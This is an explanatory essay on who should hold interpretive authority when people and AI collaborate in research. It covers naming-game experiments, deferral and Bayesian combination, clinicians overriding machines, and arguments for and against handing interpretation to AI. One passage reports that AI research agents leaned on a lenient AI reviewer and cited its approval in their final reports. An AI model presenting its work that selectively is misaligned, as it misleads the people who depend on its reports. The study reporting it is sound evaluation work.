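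The participant and the machine took turns proposing "A", "B" or "C" for each circle. They went through all ten circles 20 times, for 200 namings in total. Participants always decided for themselves whether to accept the machine's proposals. The machine followed one of three rules for theirs: the Metropolis-Hastings rule, accepting everything, or rejecting everything. Okumura and colleagues meant the machine that accepted everything to represent learning by copying, and the one that rejected everything to represent learning alone.

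They measured accuracy with the adjusted Rand index, which compares a grouping of the circles with the true groups. A score of 0 is expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, regardless of which letters the players used. The *agreement* score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the names used in the last five rounds with the joint posterior.

| Machine's rule | Participants | Accuracy of machine's signs, start to end | Machine's agreement with joint posterior | Accuracy of person's categories, start to end |
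|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings | 26 | 0.055 to 0.609 | 0.765 | 0.438 to 0.490 |
| Always accept | 20 | −0.038 to 0.469 | 0.717 | 0.394 to 0.473 |
| Always reject | 23 | −0.057 to 0.404 | 0.468 | 0.344 to 0.319 |

The firmest result is that agreement was higher for the Metropolis-Hastings machine than for the one that rejected every proposal, 0.765 against 0.468. The difference remained highly significant under the strictest correction the researchers applied. A machine that took account of the person's proposals ended up with names that better reflected what both had observed. But the researchers calculated the joint posterior with the same kind of statistical model that they had built into the machine, so the agreement score measures how closely the machine approached its intended target rather than how correctly it sorted the circles.

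The evidence is weaker for correct sorting. The score rose from 0.055 to 0.609, but the machine that rejected everything also improved, from −0.057 to 0.404, without taking any information from its partner. Much of the improvement evidently came from further analysis of the machine's own data. The difference between the two final scores, which the researchers call suggestive, was significant when they corrected for the three comparisons on that measure (p = 0.017) but not when they corrected for all fifteen in the study (p = 0.075).

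The participants' own accuracy changed little. It rose from 0.438 to 0.490 among those who worked with the Metropolis-Hastings machine, and final accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. Those paired with the machine that rejected every suggestion finished slightly below where they began, and Okumura and colleagues acknowledge that frustration may have been the reason.

### The machine that always accepted

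The more important comparison is with the machine that accepted everything, because supporters of co-creative learning claim it is better than copying the person. The Metropolis-Hastings machine scored higher on accuracy (0.609 against 0.469), but neither this difference (p = 0.173) nor the difference in agreement (p = 0.227) was significant.

The first version of the paper by Okumura and colleagues, from June 2025, reported that the Metropolis-Hastings machine was significantly more accurate (p = 0.046), based on a t-test with no correction for multiple comparisons. The revision uses tests better suited to this kind of score, corrects for multiple comparisons, and drops the claim of superior performance. The advantage it claims for the rule is that the machine checks each proposal against its own evidence.

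The two machines may still differ. A study with 26 and 20 participants, and scores that typically varied by more than 0.2 between participants, would often miss a real difference of 0.14. Simulations without people also give a reason to expect a difference. Taniguchi and colleagues had two machines name photographs of fruit and vegetables, with one machine's photographs rotated by 25 degrees. Under the Metropolis-Hastings rule, the machines reached accuracies of 0.76 and 0.77. When both accepted every name, they reached only 0.52 and 0.50, below the 0.64 and 0.65 of machines that never communicated, because each had copied names from a partner whose own naming was still unreliable.

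In the experiment with people, the machine accepted every proposal, but the person could still reject the machine's. The person could therefore absorb some of the machine's information about colour before proposing names in return, and the names the machine copied would then already have drawn on both sides' evidence. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it fits Taniguchi and colleagues' proof that the pooling works in one direction. If it is right, a machine that accepts everything does little harm as long as the person stays critical, and the case to worry about is when the person accepts everything too.

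### Better names, much the same categories

The machine also sorted the circles into private categories, separate from its signs. Under the Metropolis-Hastings rule, these categories reached a final accuracy of 0.511, compared with 0.609 for the signs. The accuracy of the categories did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.690). How the machine treated the person's proposals affected its signs more than its categories.

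Okumura and colleagues see this as consistent with collective predictive coding, which places the pooled information in the shared symbols. Their reading is fair, but it limits what "learning" can mean here. If "A" has come to mark a group of circles that differ from the rest mainly in colour, the person can use the name for those circles, but she still sees them in grey. If she were shown a new circle, she would have little basis for deciding whether it was an "A" and would have to ask the machine.

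The players named the same ten circles in every round, so the experiment doesn't show whether their shared understanding would have extended to new circles.

### How often people accepted an unsupported name

The mathematics assumes that both players follow the acceptance rule. To see how closely people did, Okumura and colleagues estimated from each participant's sorting what the rule would have recommended, and fitted a straight line to the actual decisions:

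P(accept) = 0.645 × r + 0.201.

When r is 1, the rule is to accept every time, but the line gives 0.645 + 0.201 = 0.846, so people refused about 15% of these proposals. When r is 0.5, the line gives about 0.52, close to what the rule requires. When r is 0, the person's own model provides no support for the proposed name and the rule is never to accept, but the line gives 0.201, so people accepted about a fifth of these proposals.

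People accepted well-supported names about four times as often as unsupported ones, so their decisions did follow the evidence. But some participants must have accepted unsupported names much more often than others, because the standard deviation of the intercept across participants was 0.187, almost as large as the intercept itself. Some of these acceptances may also reflect errors in the researchers' estimate of what a participant believed.

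An earlier experiment with pairs of people found even more unsupported acceptance. In *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023) had ten pairs name coloured circles from separate rooms. The Metropolis-Hastings rule predicted their decisions better than four alternative rules did, but the fitted line had a slope of 0.5105 and an intercept of 0.4842, which means they accepted nearly half of the names for which their own sorting gave no support.

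The two intercepts don't establish that people are harder on machines than on one another, because the games also differed. In the earlier experiment, both players saw the same images and chose among five names, while in the later one they had different information and three names. No study has yet had people play the same game with both kinds of partner.

### What the game takes for granted

The circles were simple and the letters had no meaning until the players gave them one, but "cost" and "distrust" already have meanings when the study starts. A researcher can't set aside the associations each word carries just because a model has proposed a different use.

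The game also assumes perfect joint attention, which the software provided by showing both players the same circle. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (2026) makes this dependence explicit in the theory, where one party's private conclusions bear on the other's because both concern the same cause. In an interview, the researcher may be responding to the patient's laugh while the model's label depends on the word "price". Each would then be accepting or rejecting names for a different thing, and the mismatch would go unnoticed.

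The naming game also had correct answers, because the circles belonged to three groups that the experimenters knew and the players did not. A disagreement therefore usually meant that at least one player lacked information. The researcher and the model, however, could both have the full recording and transcript and still disagree about how to label the patient's remark, because they could differ on whether the study should classify a complaint by its topic or by the feeling behind it. The naming game would eventually produce a shared label for the remark, but it would do so by treating a disagreement about the purpose of the study as a disagreement about evidence.

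Okumura and colleagues say that the experiment does not establish any alignment of values or goals, and they present the step from shared names to shared values as a hypothesis.

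## The case for giving authority to whichever side is more reliable

In the naming game, the more certain player has more influence, whether or not its certainty is justified. King (2026), who helped build Adam, a laboratory robot that chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes, argues for a different rule in research. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, he writes that whichever person, machine or combination has proved most reliable at a task should have the most influence over it, and that a scientist shouldn't override a well-validated machine conclusion merely because it conflicts with intuition.

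The rule also limits machines, because a high score on unrelated benchmarks doesn't give a system authority. For example, a model that counts mentions of price perfectly has shown only that it can count them. King keeps legal responsibility separate from this kind of authority and wants people to remain accountable. The researcher in the interview study might therefore have to answer for a conclusion he had no good reason to change, much as an engineer signs off on a calculation that software performed.

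Giving authority to the less reliable side leads to more mistakes. If a machine reads 90 scans in 100 correctly and a doctor reads 80, always following the doctor means ten more mistakes per 100 scans, and patients suffer as a result. King adds that the right division of work changes over time. After losing to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people and programs played as teams. The person's contribution was valuable while the programs were imperfect, but King points out that it can become useless or harmful as the programs improve. He expects the same in science, so a person or machine that has authority today would keep it only by remaining the more reliable side.

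### Passing each case to the better judge

One way to apply the rule is *learning to defer*, in which a system decides case by case whether to answer or to pass the question to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions: a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should give it. An ideal rejector would pass case *x* to the expert whenever

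P(expert is right | x) > P(classifier is right | x).

Training takes the expert's record into account, so the classifier can be trained to do well on the cases where the expert is weak. The best classifier to pair with the expert may therefore be worse on its own than one trained to handle every case.

The expert may also have information that the classifier lacks. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who has the patient's medical records while the classifier has only the chest X-ray. The rejector also has only the X-ray, so its estimate of whether the doctor will do better can't take into account what is in the records.

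Suppose the researcher and the model must judge from each interview whether the patient stopped taking the medicine, which pharmacy records can later confirm. Half the patients say so plainly and half only hint at it. The model is better at judging the patients who speak plainly, and the researcher is better at judging those who hint.

| Who decides | Plain speakers | Hinters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
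| Model | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Researcher | 80% | 85% | 82.5% |
| The better judge for each kind | 95% | 85% | 90% |

The researcher has the better overall record, but letting him decide every case would give up 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. Overall reliability is therefore too coarse a standard for assigning authority if the task contains different kinds of case.

Now suppose that whoever allocates the cases picks the better judge only some of the time. Always picking the worse one would give an accuracy of (80% + 65%) / 2 = 72.5%, and always picking the better one gives 90%. If the allocator picks correctly with probability *q* on both kinds of case, the accuracy in percent is

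72.5 + 17.5q.

At q = 0.7 this comes to 84.75%, so more than two thirds of the possible gain over the researcher is lost. Below q = 4/7, or about 57%, the researcher would do better alone. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives 81.25%, which is better than the model alone but worse than the researcher alone.

The allocator also has to learn these percentages from a limited number of scored cases. If the two parties' errors are independent, 100 interviews of each kind give a margin of error of about 12 points on the 20-point gap among the hinters, so that gap would probably show. The margin on the overall gap of 2.5 points is about 7 points, so the less reliable side might easily come out ahead in the overall records. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the general point that a gain from combining a person and a machine is hard to guarantee when estimates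 of their reliability are uncertain.

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of 50 works, report that letting the machine answer whenever its confidence passes a threshold is enough only under restrictive conditions. One weakness of this rule is that the model's confidence does not indicate whether the researcher in the example would do better.

### Merging two judgements

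Unlike deferral, which uses only one party's answer, Bayesian combination uses both. It works best when each party is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Suppose half of all patients stopped the medicine. For one patient, the model estimates an 80% probability that she stopped (odds of 4 to 1), and the researcher estimates 30% (odds of 3 to 7). If their errors are independent, the combined odds are the product, 12 to 7, or a probability of 63%. If the researcher had estimated 70%, the combined odds would have been 28 to 3, or 90%, which is higher than either estimate.

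That increase is justified only if the two have different evidence. If both relied on the same remark, the researcher's agreement adds little, and multiplying the odds counts the remark twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models an ideal user who allows correctly for this overlap in evidence. Consulting the machine never makes her less accurate, but it helps her less as the overlap and her own expertise grow. In this model, any failure to benefit comes from the way people use the advice.

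Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derived how much a weaker partner can add. Let *d* be how far a party's score for the right answer typically stands above its scores for wrong ones, measured in units of its random error. If the stronger party has d_s, the weaker has d_w, and their errors have correlation ρ, a rearrangement of their formula gives the strength of the best combination:

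d² = d_s² + (d_w − ρd_s)² / (1 − ρ²).

The second term is the weaker party's contribution. Its opinion deserves positive weight only if d_w is greater than ρd_s, meaning that the ratio of its skill to the stronger party's exceeds the correlation between their errors. (Below that point the formula still yields a gain, but only by treating the weaker party's support for an answer as evidence against that answer.) In a choice between two answers, d_s = 2 and d_w = 1.5 correspond to accuracies of 92.1% and 85.6%. The pair reaches 93.5% if the correlation is 0.4, but only 92.2% if it is 0.7, which makes the weaker party hardly worth consulting.

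Those correlations are close to what Steyvers and colleagues measured when they had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A person paired with a machine could therefore beat two machines even when the person was less accurate than either of them, but only if the person and the machine were fairly close in accuracy.

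Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found a similar benefit on a task closer to research. Neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 read two versions of an abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the original. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a human judgement improved every team of models. The improvement was no longer reliable when the researchers ignored how confident each party was. The researchers chose these 2023 models because experts might have had nothing to add to a vastly superior partner. The result therefore shows that a slightly less accurate person can help, but not that experts would still help a current model.

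### Whether people know when to delegate

In both experiments, software combined the judgements using weights learned from scored cases. In ordinary work, the person usually sees the machine's answer and decides whether to follow it. Moghaddam and Alipour report that people systematically know too little about their own abilities and the machine's to delegate well.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) give a simple test for such decisions. Suppose that when the person and the machine agree, their shared answer is final. Each time the person correctly overrides the machine, there is one more right answer than the machine would have given alone, and each mistaken override means one fewer. The person therefore improves on the machine only if more than half of the overrides are right.

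They applied the test to seven sets of medical decisions. In each, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the machine's diagnosis and then made a final decision. The last column, calculated from their counts, covers the cases where clinicians kept their own answer when the machine disagreed.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
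| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 of 440 (46%) |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 of 1,059 (39%) |
| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 of 686 (49%) |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 of 839 (59%) |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,205 (79%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 of 54 (83%) |

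The clinicians failed the test in the four tasks where the machine was clearly more accurate. This is partly because a more accurate machine is right in more of the disagreements. But the knee study also suggests that the radiologists were poor at choosing when to insist. They disagreed with the machine in 507 cases, and their first answer was right in 44% of them. In the 440 cases where they kept that answer, it was right only slightly more often, at 46%. The endoscopists who looked for colorectal lesions chose much better. Their first answers were right in 58% of disagreements, and the ones they kept were right in 79%.

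In the four failures that Campagner and colleagues report, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by holding on to their own judgement, which is the behaviour King warns against. In the knee study, radiologists wrongly rejected the machine's answer 238 times and wrongly gave up their own only 21 times. Mistaken rejections outnumbered mistaken acceptances by roughly six to one or more in all four failures. These counts fit less well with the explanation Campagner and colleagues suggest, a "dominance trap" in which a strong machine can erode people's willingness to correct it. However, all four tasks used a simulated AI system, and people who have just written down a diagnosis may be reluctant to abandon it.

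Intuition can still be useful evidence. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) asked people to think aloud while they used a machine's predictions and explanations. Some rejected wrong predictions because they had a strong sense of the right outcome. Others noticed that the explanation gave weight to a feature that shouldn't matter, or recognised signs that the prediction was unreliable. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema, when an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should override the formula. But people make mistakes when they treat too many cases as exceptions of this kind, and the only way to find out whether they do is to record how often their overrides turn out to be right.

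Relying on whoever feels more confident works only if both parties are calibrated, and often neither is, according to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025). In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 18 percentage points for the AI system and 16 for people. The researchers reduced these gaps to about 8 and 4 points with a statistical adjustment based on questions whose answers they already knew.

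Training might help people directly. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes a method in which a person answers an example, then sees the correct answer alongside the machine's and learns whether she should have deferred. She then compares two contrasting cases and writes her own rule for when to rely on the machine. The researcher could learn this way that the model misreads hints, if somebody had the pharmacy records.

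### When there is no answer key

All of these methods need cases with known answers, whether to train the rejector, set the weights in a Bayesian combination, adjust confidence or train the person. The remark about the price change has no known answer, so the researcher can't say that either he or the model has been right about such remarks 85% of the time, and he can't use the rule to decide whom to follow.

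He could ask a panel of experienced coders and treat the majority's label as correct, but that would give the panel authority over the interpretation. He could also point to the model's record on questions that have an answer key, such as whether the patient stopped the medicine. But King's own warning about unrelated benchmarks applies here, because a model that is good at establishing what a patient did may not be good at deciding what she meant.

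When competence is uncertain, King proposes replacing appeals to status with independent analyses and *discriminating experiments*, for which rival interpretations predict different results. The researcher could take 200 patients who had made similar remarks, offer half of them a lower price, and have someone phone the other half to explain the change. More of the first group should return to the medicine if most of the remarks are about cost, and more of the second group should if most are about distrust.

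That result might be all that matters to a clinic deciding how to spend its money, and it would be better evidence than either side's opinion of the transcripts. But it wouldn't establish what the first patient meant, because a phone call could bring back someone who was worried about money if the caller happened to mention a discount. Many interpretations also concern people and events that nobody can experiment on, as when a historian asks whether a letter was ironic.

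Several people and models could code the remark independently, but their agreement would be informative only if they tended to make different mistakes. King warns that people and machines may make the same mistakes because both draw on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. Five language models, for example, might all choose "cost" because they give too much weight to explicit words. When analyses disagree, King recommends finding out why instead of averaging the answers. That is good advice, but if the coders disagree about the purpose of the study, their records of accuracy cannot resolve the disagreement.

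The rule therefore applies to a large part of the interview study, but not all of it. It can settle who should judge whether a patient stopped the medicine or whether a price really changed. Other judgements involve choosing important questions and interpreting explanatory significance, which King says people currently do better, though he calls these present tendencies rather than permanent boundaries. On his view, such judgements would pass to machines if machines became demonstrably better at them. Others hold that some judgements belong to people however accurate machines become.

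### A test on unpublished research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined research judgement where no answer key exists. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One asked about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps by itself, worked on each question for six days, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

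The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, which included repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The two reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, but both rejected the finished papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The studies were rejected mainly because of the evidence the agents chose and the conclusions they drew from it. In the personas study, the agent used a few character traits that looked hand-picked and a measure that the reviewer thought might be circular. In the other study, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap" and also found no original positive contribution. Both reviewers complained that the writing hid the important points.

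On this evidence, King's rule would put the agents in charge of the engineering and let people decide which data could answer the question and what the results meant. But the evidence is thin. It covers two papers, and the reviewers, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated the second study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same faults, although that agent found a suitable real-world dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data. They plan to test stronger models, and under King's rule a better result would give the agents more authority.

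The agents also had to decide whose criticism to trust. They sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, one of which was much more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The stricter AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues would need to test the same reviewers on good papers to find out whether the stricter ones had earned some authority over the agents.

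## The case for leaving the final interpretation to people

King would hand interpretation to machines if they became demonstrably better at it. Other researchers would leave it with people even then, but they disagree about how much machines should be allowed to help. Some would let them propose interpretations, find passages and check the work, as long as a person decides what the results mean. Others want no generative AI at any stage of certain kinds of interpretive research. These two positions rest on different arguments, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

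### Science with a perfect oracle

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that machines may assist but people should decide. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. If it supplied a vaccine against a new virus, people should use the vaccine, but nobody could say why it worked or continue the research if the oracle disappeared. Someone would still have to choose the questions and decide what the answers meant for people.

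Many arguments for human control rely on the mistakes models make, so they weaken as models improve. To avoid this weakness, Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than researchers at the core tasks of science. They make no assumption about whether it shares human values.

Their argument starts from the claim that one of science's indispensable aims is *durable collective human understanding*, a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works, which it passes on to newcomers. People can know something by taking someone's word for it, but to understand it they have to grasp it themselves. The researcher in the interview study could know from a reliable model's output that patients at one clinic distrusted its staff, but to understand this he would have to be able to explain which remarks supported the conclusion and what would make him abandon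 it. The community would also have to keep the skills to do such work without depending on a particular AI system.

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons to value this understanding. It is worth having for its own sake, it lets people notice and correct failures, and a society that can't contest what it relies on can't really decide what to pursue. Their argument assumes superior AI, but they say the second reason still applies because a system with an excellent record might go wrong in a new field or pursue ends that people don't share. People can't rule this out without a check that doesn't depend entirely on the system. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would matter less if people could verify that a system was aligned with human values, and in that case they rely on the other two.

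### A test for delegating research

Heidari and Mohseni turn this aim into a two-part test for handing a research task to AI:

- **Human understanding.** The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction.** Accountable people must judge which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends.

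Under human direction, the institutions and communities that the research affects have authority over its goals, priorities and uses, while researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations. In the interview study, the researcher would decide whether remarks about price express distrust, and the clinic and its patients would decide whether restoring trust mattered more than lowering prices. According to the paper, the boundary is not sharp, because choosing a method can also involve value judgments, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences.

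Under the test, researchers can delegate the most in validation, when they check that their own results reproduce. Checking doesn't create new understanding, so people lose little by leaving it to a machine. AI could confirm that every quotation traces back to the original interview, an example from the paper that suits the interview study well. It could also correct a mislabelled axis. But if correcting an error changes a result, the researchers must understand what went wrong, or they can no longer defend the claim.

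Heidari and Mohseni want researchers to make the final judgement about what results mean, and a named author to answer for each conclusion. If AI interprets the results, the community has only the AI's output to rely on, which fails the first part of the test even when the interpretation is correct. They also advise researchers to form their own view before asking AI for alternatives. They offer this as good practice rather than a rule, because outside supervised settings nobody can see whether a researcher did so. Reviewers and colleagues can instead check whether the authors can defend their interpretation without AI.

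A researcher could pass that check by adopting the model's label, "cost", and then learning the arguments for it. Perhaps he should pass by the paper's standard, since he can now explain and contest the claim. But passing would not show whether he had ever seriously considered "distrust".

In the paper's disclosure, Heidari reports that she wrote the thesis, outline and initial draft without AI, but that the wording of the two-part test came from suggestions by Anthropic's Claude, which she adopted with minor changes. This is consistent with the test if she can defend the wording, but readers could not have known the wording's origin from the finished text.

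Heidari and Mohseni also consider an AI that understands human values perfectly and could therefore say what a finding means for people. They compare it to a machine that predicts elections with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The comparison works for deciding what the clinic should do about a finding, but less well for deciding what the patient meant by her remark, since no vote could change that. The case for having people decide what she meant has to rest mainly on understanding.

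### Verified findings and understood findings

In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that one of its internal models had produced. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Heidari and Mohseni use the release to show that people can establish that a result is correct without understanding it.

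A finding can be called *verified* when it has passed checks that the research community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It is *understood* when members of that community can also explain, defend and contest it. A theorem with a valid Lean proof that no mathematician has grasped is verified but not understood. Even a mathematician who goes through the proof line by line may learn that the theorem holds without learning why.

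Mathematicians faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their proof relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could, and mathematicians debated whether it proved the theorem or merely showed that it was true. They came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its overall strategy and could understand both that strategy and the program. Heidari and Mohseni warn that AI-generated proofs may come with no strategy that any human understands. Mathematicians will have to read OpenAI's manuscripts to find out how many are like this, and some may use familiar ideas.

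The paper proposes four rules for AI-found results that people may not understand. Authors who report such a result should state whether any human can explain why it holds. Authors who build on a result that nobody understands should say so. Funders and institutions should pay for and credit the work of explaining these results. That work should start with findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that affect people's ability to set direction.

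These labels suit mathematics better than interviews, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but nothing comparable can establish whether the patient meant "distrust". If a second team coded the same excerpts and reached the same totals, that would show only that both teams had applied the codes consistently. Heidari and Mohseni define an understood finding as a verified one that people can also explain, so a strict reader might give the researcher's interpretation neither label, however well he defended it. The two-part test avoids this difficulty because it requires only that people can understand, defend and contest the claim.

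### Slower cures, trusted experts and machine colleagues

Heidari and Mohseni say their test governs what scientists record as understood, not what society may use. This is their reply to the objection that people would die waiting for human-led research if AI could cure a disease years sooner by working alone. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. They could likewise prescribe an AI-found drug that had succeeded in clinical trials while researchers tried to find out why it worked. In exceptional emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni would even let researchers hand investigation and interpretation wholly to AI. The affected groups or their representatives would have to approve this democratically, the researchers would have to disclose it, and explaining the results later would be a priority.

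The emergency procedure addresses the fear that the test would keep working treatments from patients. Research would still be slower, and the paper concedes that resources spent explaining results that already work can't be used to find new ones. The procedure could also be slow, since democratic approval takes time.

Another objection is that scientists already depend on expertise they lack. Few physicists can derive the results behind their instruments, and the philosopher Ortmann argues that relying on AI likewise requires only that it has been shown to be reliable. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a physicist trusts a specialist, somebody in the community understands the instrument and can be questioned and held to account, which isn't the case when no human understands an AI's result.

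This is their most convincing reply, because it identifies a real difference between the two kinds of dependence. But it applies only to results that nobody understands. A model may be able to explain its result, and once one mathematician has learned it, colleagues can depend on her as they would on any specialist. The reply therefore supports requiring somebody to learn the result, but not requiring people to do the work that produced it.

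The critic may then ask why the community has to be human, since AI systems that generate, explain and criticise claims might count as members, and their understanding as part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni respond that understanding serves human ends only when humans hold it. They add that current AI systems have no reputation at stake when they make claims and can't be sanctioned as human members are, although their developers can be held to account.

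The point about human ends largely repeats the paper's premise, so it does little to persuade someone who thinks science should seek understanding regardless of who has it. The point about accountability is a good reason to keep people in charge now. But it describes current institutions, and the paper accepts that future AI systems might gain the standing to answer for their claims. The wider community would then have to decide how to share the direction of research with them. The reply therefore doesn't establish that people should always have sole authority over interpretation.

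### Why some researchers refuse AI altogether

In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue on behalf of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries that using generative AI is inconsistent with *reflexive* methods, in which researchers examine how their own viewpoint shapes the analysis. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, both co-authors of the statement, developed one such method, reflexive thematic analysis, for finding patterns of meaning in texts such as interviews.

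In a blog post on the method, Glessmer (2026) quotes Braun and Clarke, who treat the researcher's subjectivity as a resource, reject the usual idea of researcher bias, and deny that coding can ever be accurate. Suppose the researcher in the interview study once gave up a treatment himself after a hospital changed his bill without explanation. In conventional coding, he might worry that this made him too quick to see distrust, and ask a second coder to check his labels. In a reflexive analysis, he would write about how the experience helped him notice the patient's complaint that nobody told her why, and ask what it might lead him to overlook.

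A *positioned* researcher is someone like this, whose place in the world affects what he notices and who can explain how. A model's output also reflects viewpoints, because the model learned from text that people wrote, but it has no memory of a bill of its own. Jowsey and colleagues argue that the analysis needs a subjective, positioned and reflexive human, so a model can't take over part of it and leave the method intact.

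An earlier post by Glessmer (2026) lists the statement's three grounds: generative AI cannot make meaning, people should do qualitative research, and the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter toxic content. The signatories describe the last ground as more ethical than methodological but consider all three connected. Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, an opinion piece against the statement, quotes the statement's conclusion that generative AI is "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", which would rule out even a first pass at coding.

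The statement doesn't cover every study that uses interviews. If the researcher wrote fixed definitions for "cost" and "distrust" and measured how often two coders agreed, he would be treating coding as something that can be accurate, and so would not be doing reflexive thematic analysis. The statement also didn't describe a settled practice among qualitative researchers. Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*, interviewed 20 of them in mid-2024 and found that 14 were actively exploring language models for collecting or analysing data. Most of the 20 were doctoral students, and the team found some through personal networks, so the proportion may not hold more widely.

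### Replies to the refusal

De Paoli answered the statement in *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As Wang and Kuang (2026) summarise his argument in *Beyond One User and One Model*, the statement confuses assisting researchers with replacing them, and a model can prompt better questions without determining the answers as long as the researcher stays in charge. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, likewise argue that total rejection reflects a misunderstanding of current practice and could isolate qualitative research. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object to treating generative AI as a single method because the term covers many different models, many of which scholars can configure for their own purposes.

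The earlier paper *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) argues more boldly that researchers should study what happens when an artificial system performs an analysis, instead of concentrating on the method itself. It draws on Alan Turing, who proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of what they can do. But a good result in such a study wouldn't answer Jowsey and colleagues, who could accept that a machine had produced excellent themes and still deny that it had done a reflexive analysis.

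The argument about assistance challenges the signatories more directly. If the researcher remains reflexive when a colleague suggests another interpretation, they need to explain why a model's suggestion is different. Wang and Kuang raise one possible difference when discussing their proposal for a model that helps a team compare interpretations. They intend the model to structure what the team sees without interpreting it, but ask whether a system that determines which debates happen is already interpreting the data. For example, the researcher might decide what 40 excerpts about unexplained changes mean, but only after a model has grouped them together.

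Greenhalgh's March 2026 article from the University of Oxford, *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, endorses the core concerns about meaning-making, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm, but denies that they justify rejecting every use of AI. It proposes separating AI-led analysis from human-led practices, and moving the dispute from a choice between adoption and refusal to the question of who has *epistemic authority*, the standing to settle what is claimed as knowledge from the analysis.

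This makes some cases easy to classify. The analysis is AI-led if the researcher uploads all 1,000 excerpts, asks for five themes and publishes them, and human-led if he asks the model to find a passage he half remembers. The case with 40 excerpts is harder, because the researcher has authority over the conclusion but the model has influenced the evidence he considers.

### Which arguments better models could overturn

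Boudourides (2026), in *LLMs for qualitative and mixed-methods social network analysis*, separates two kinds of claim that often appear together in this debate. *Capability claims* concern what current models can and can't do, so tests can overturn them. *Methodological commitments* concern what a kind of research requires, however well a model performs. For Boudourides, the recommendation that models assist while researchers interpret is a methodological commitment, since interpretive authority, accountability and reflexivity are part of what qualitative research is.

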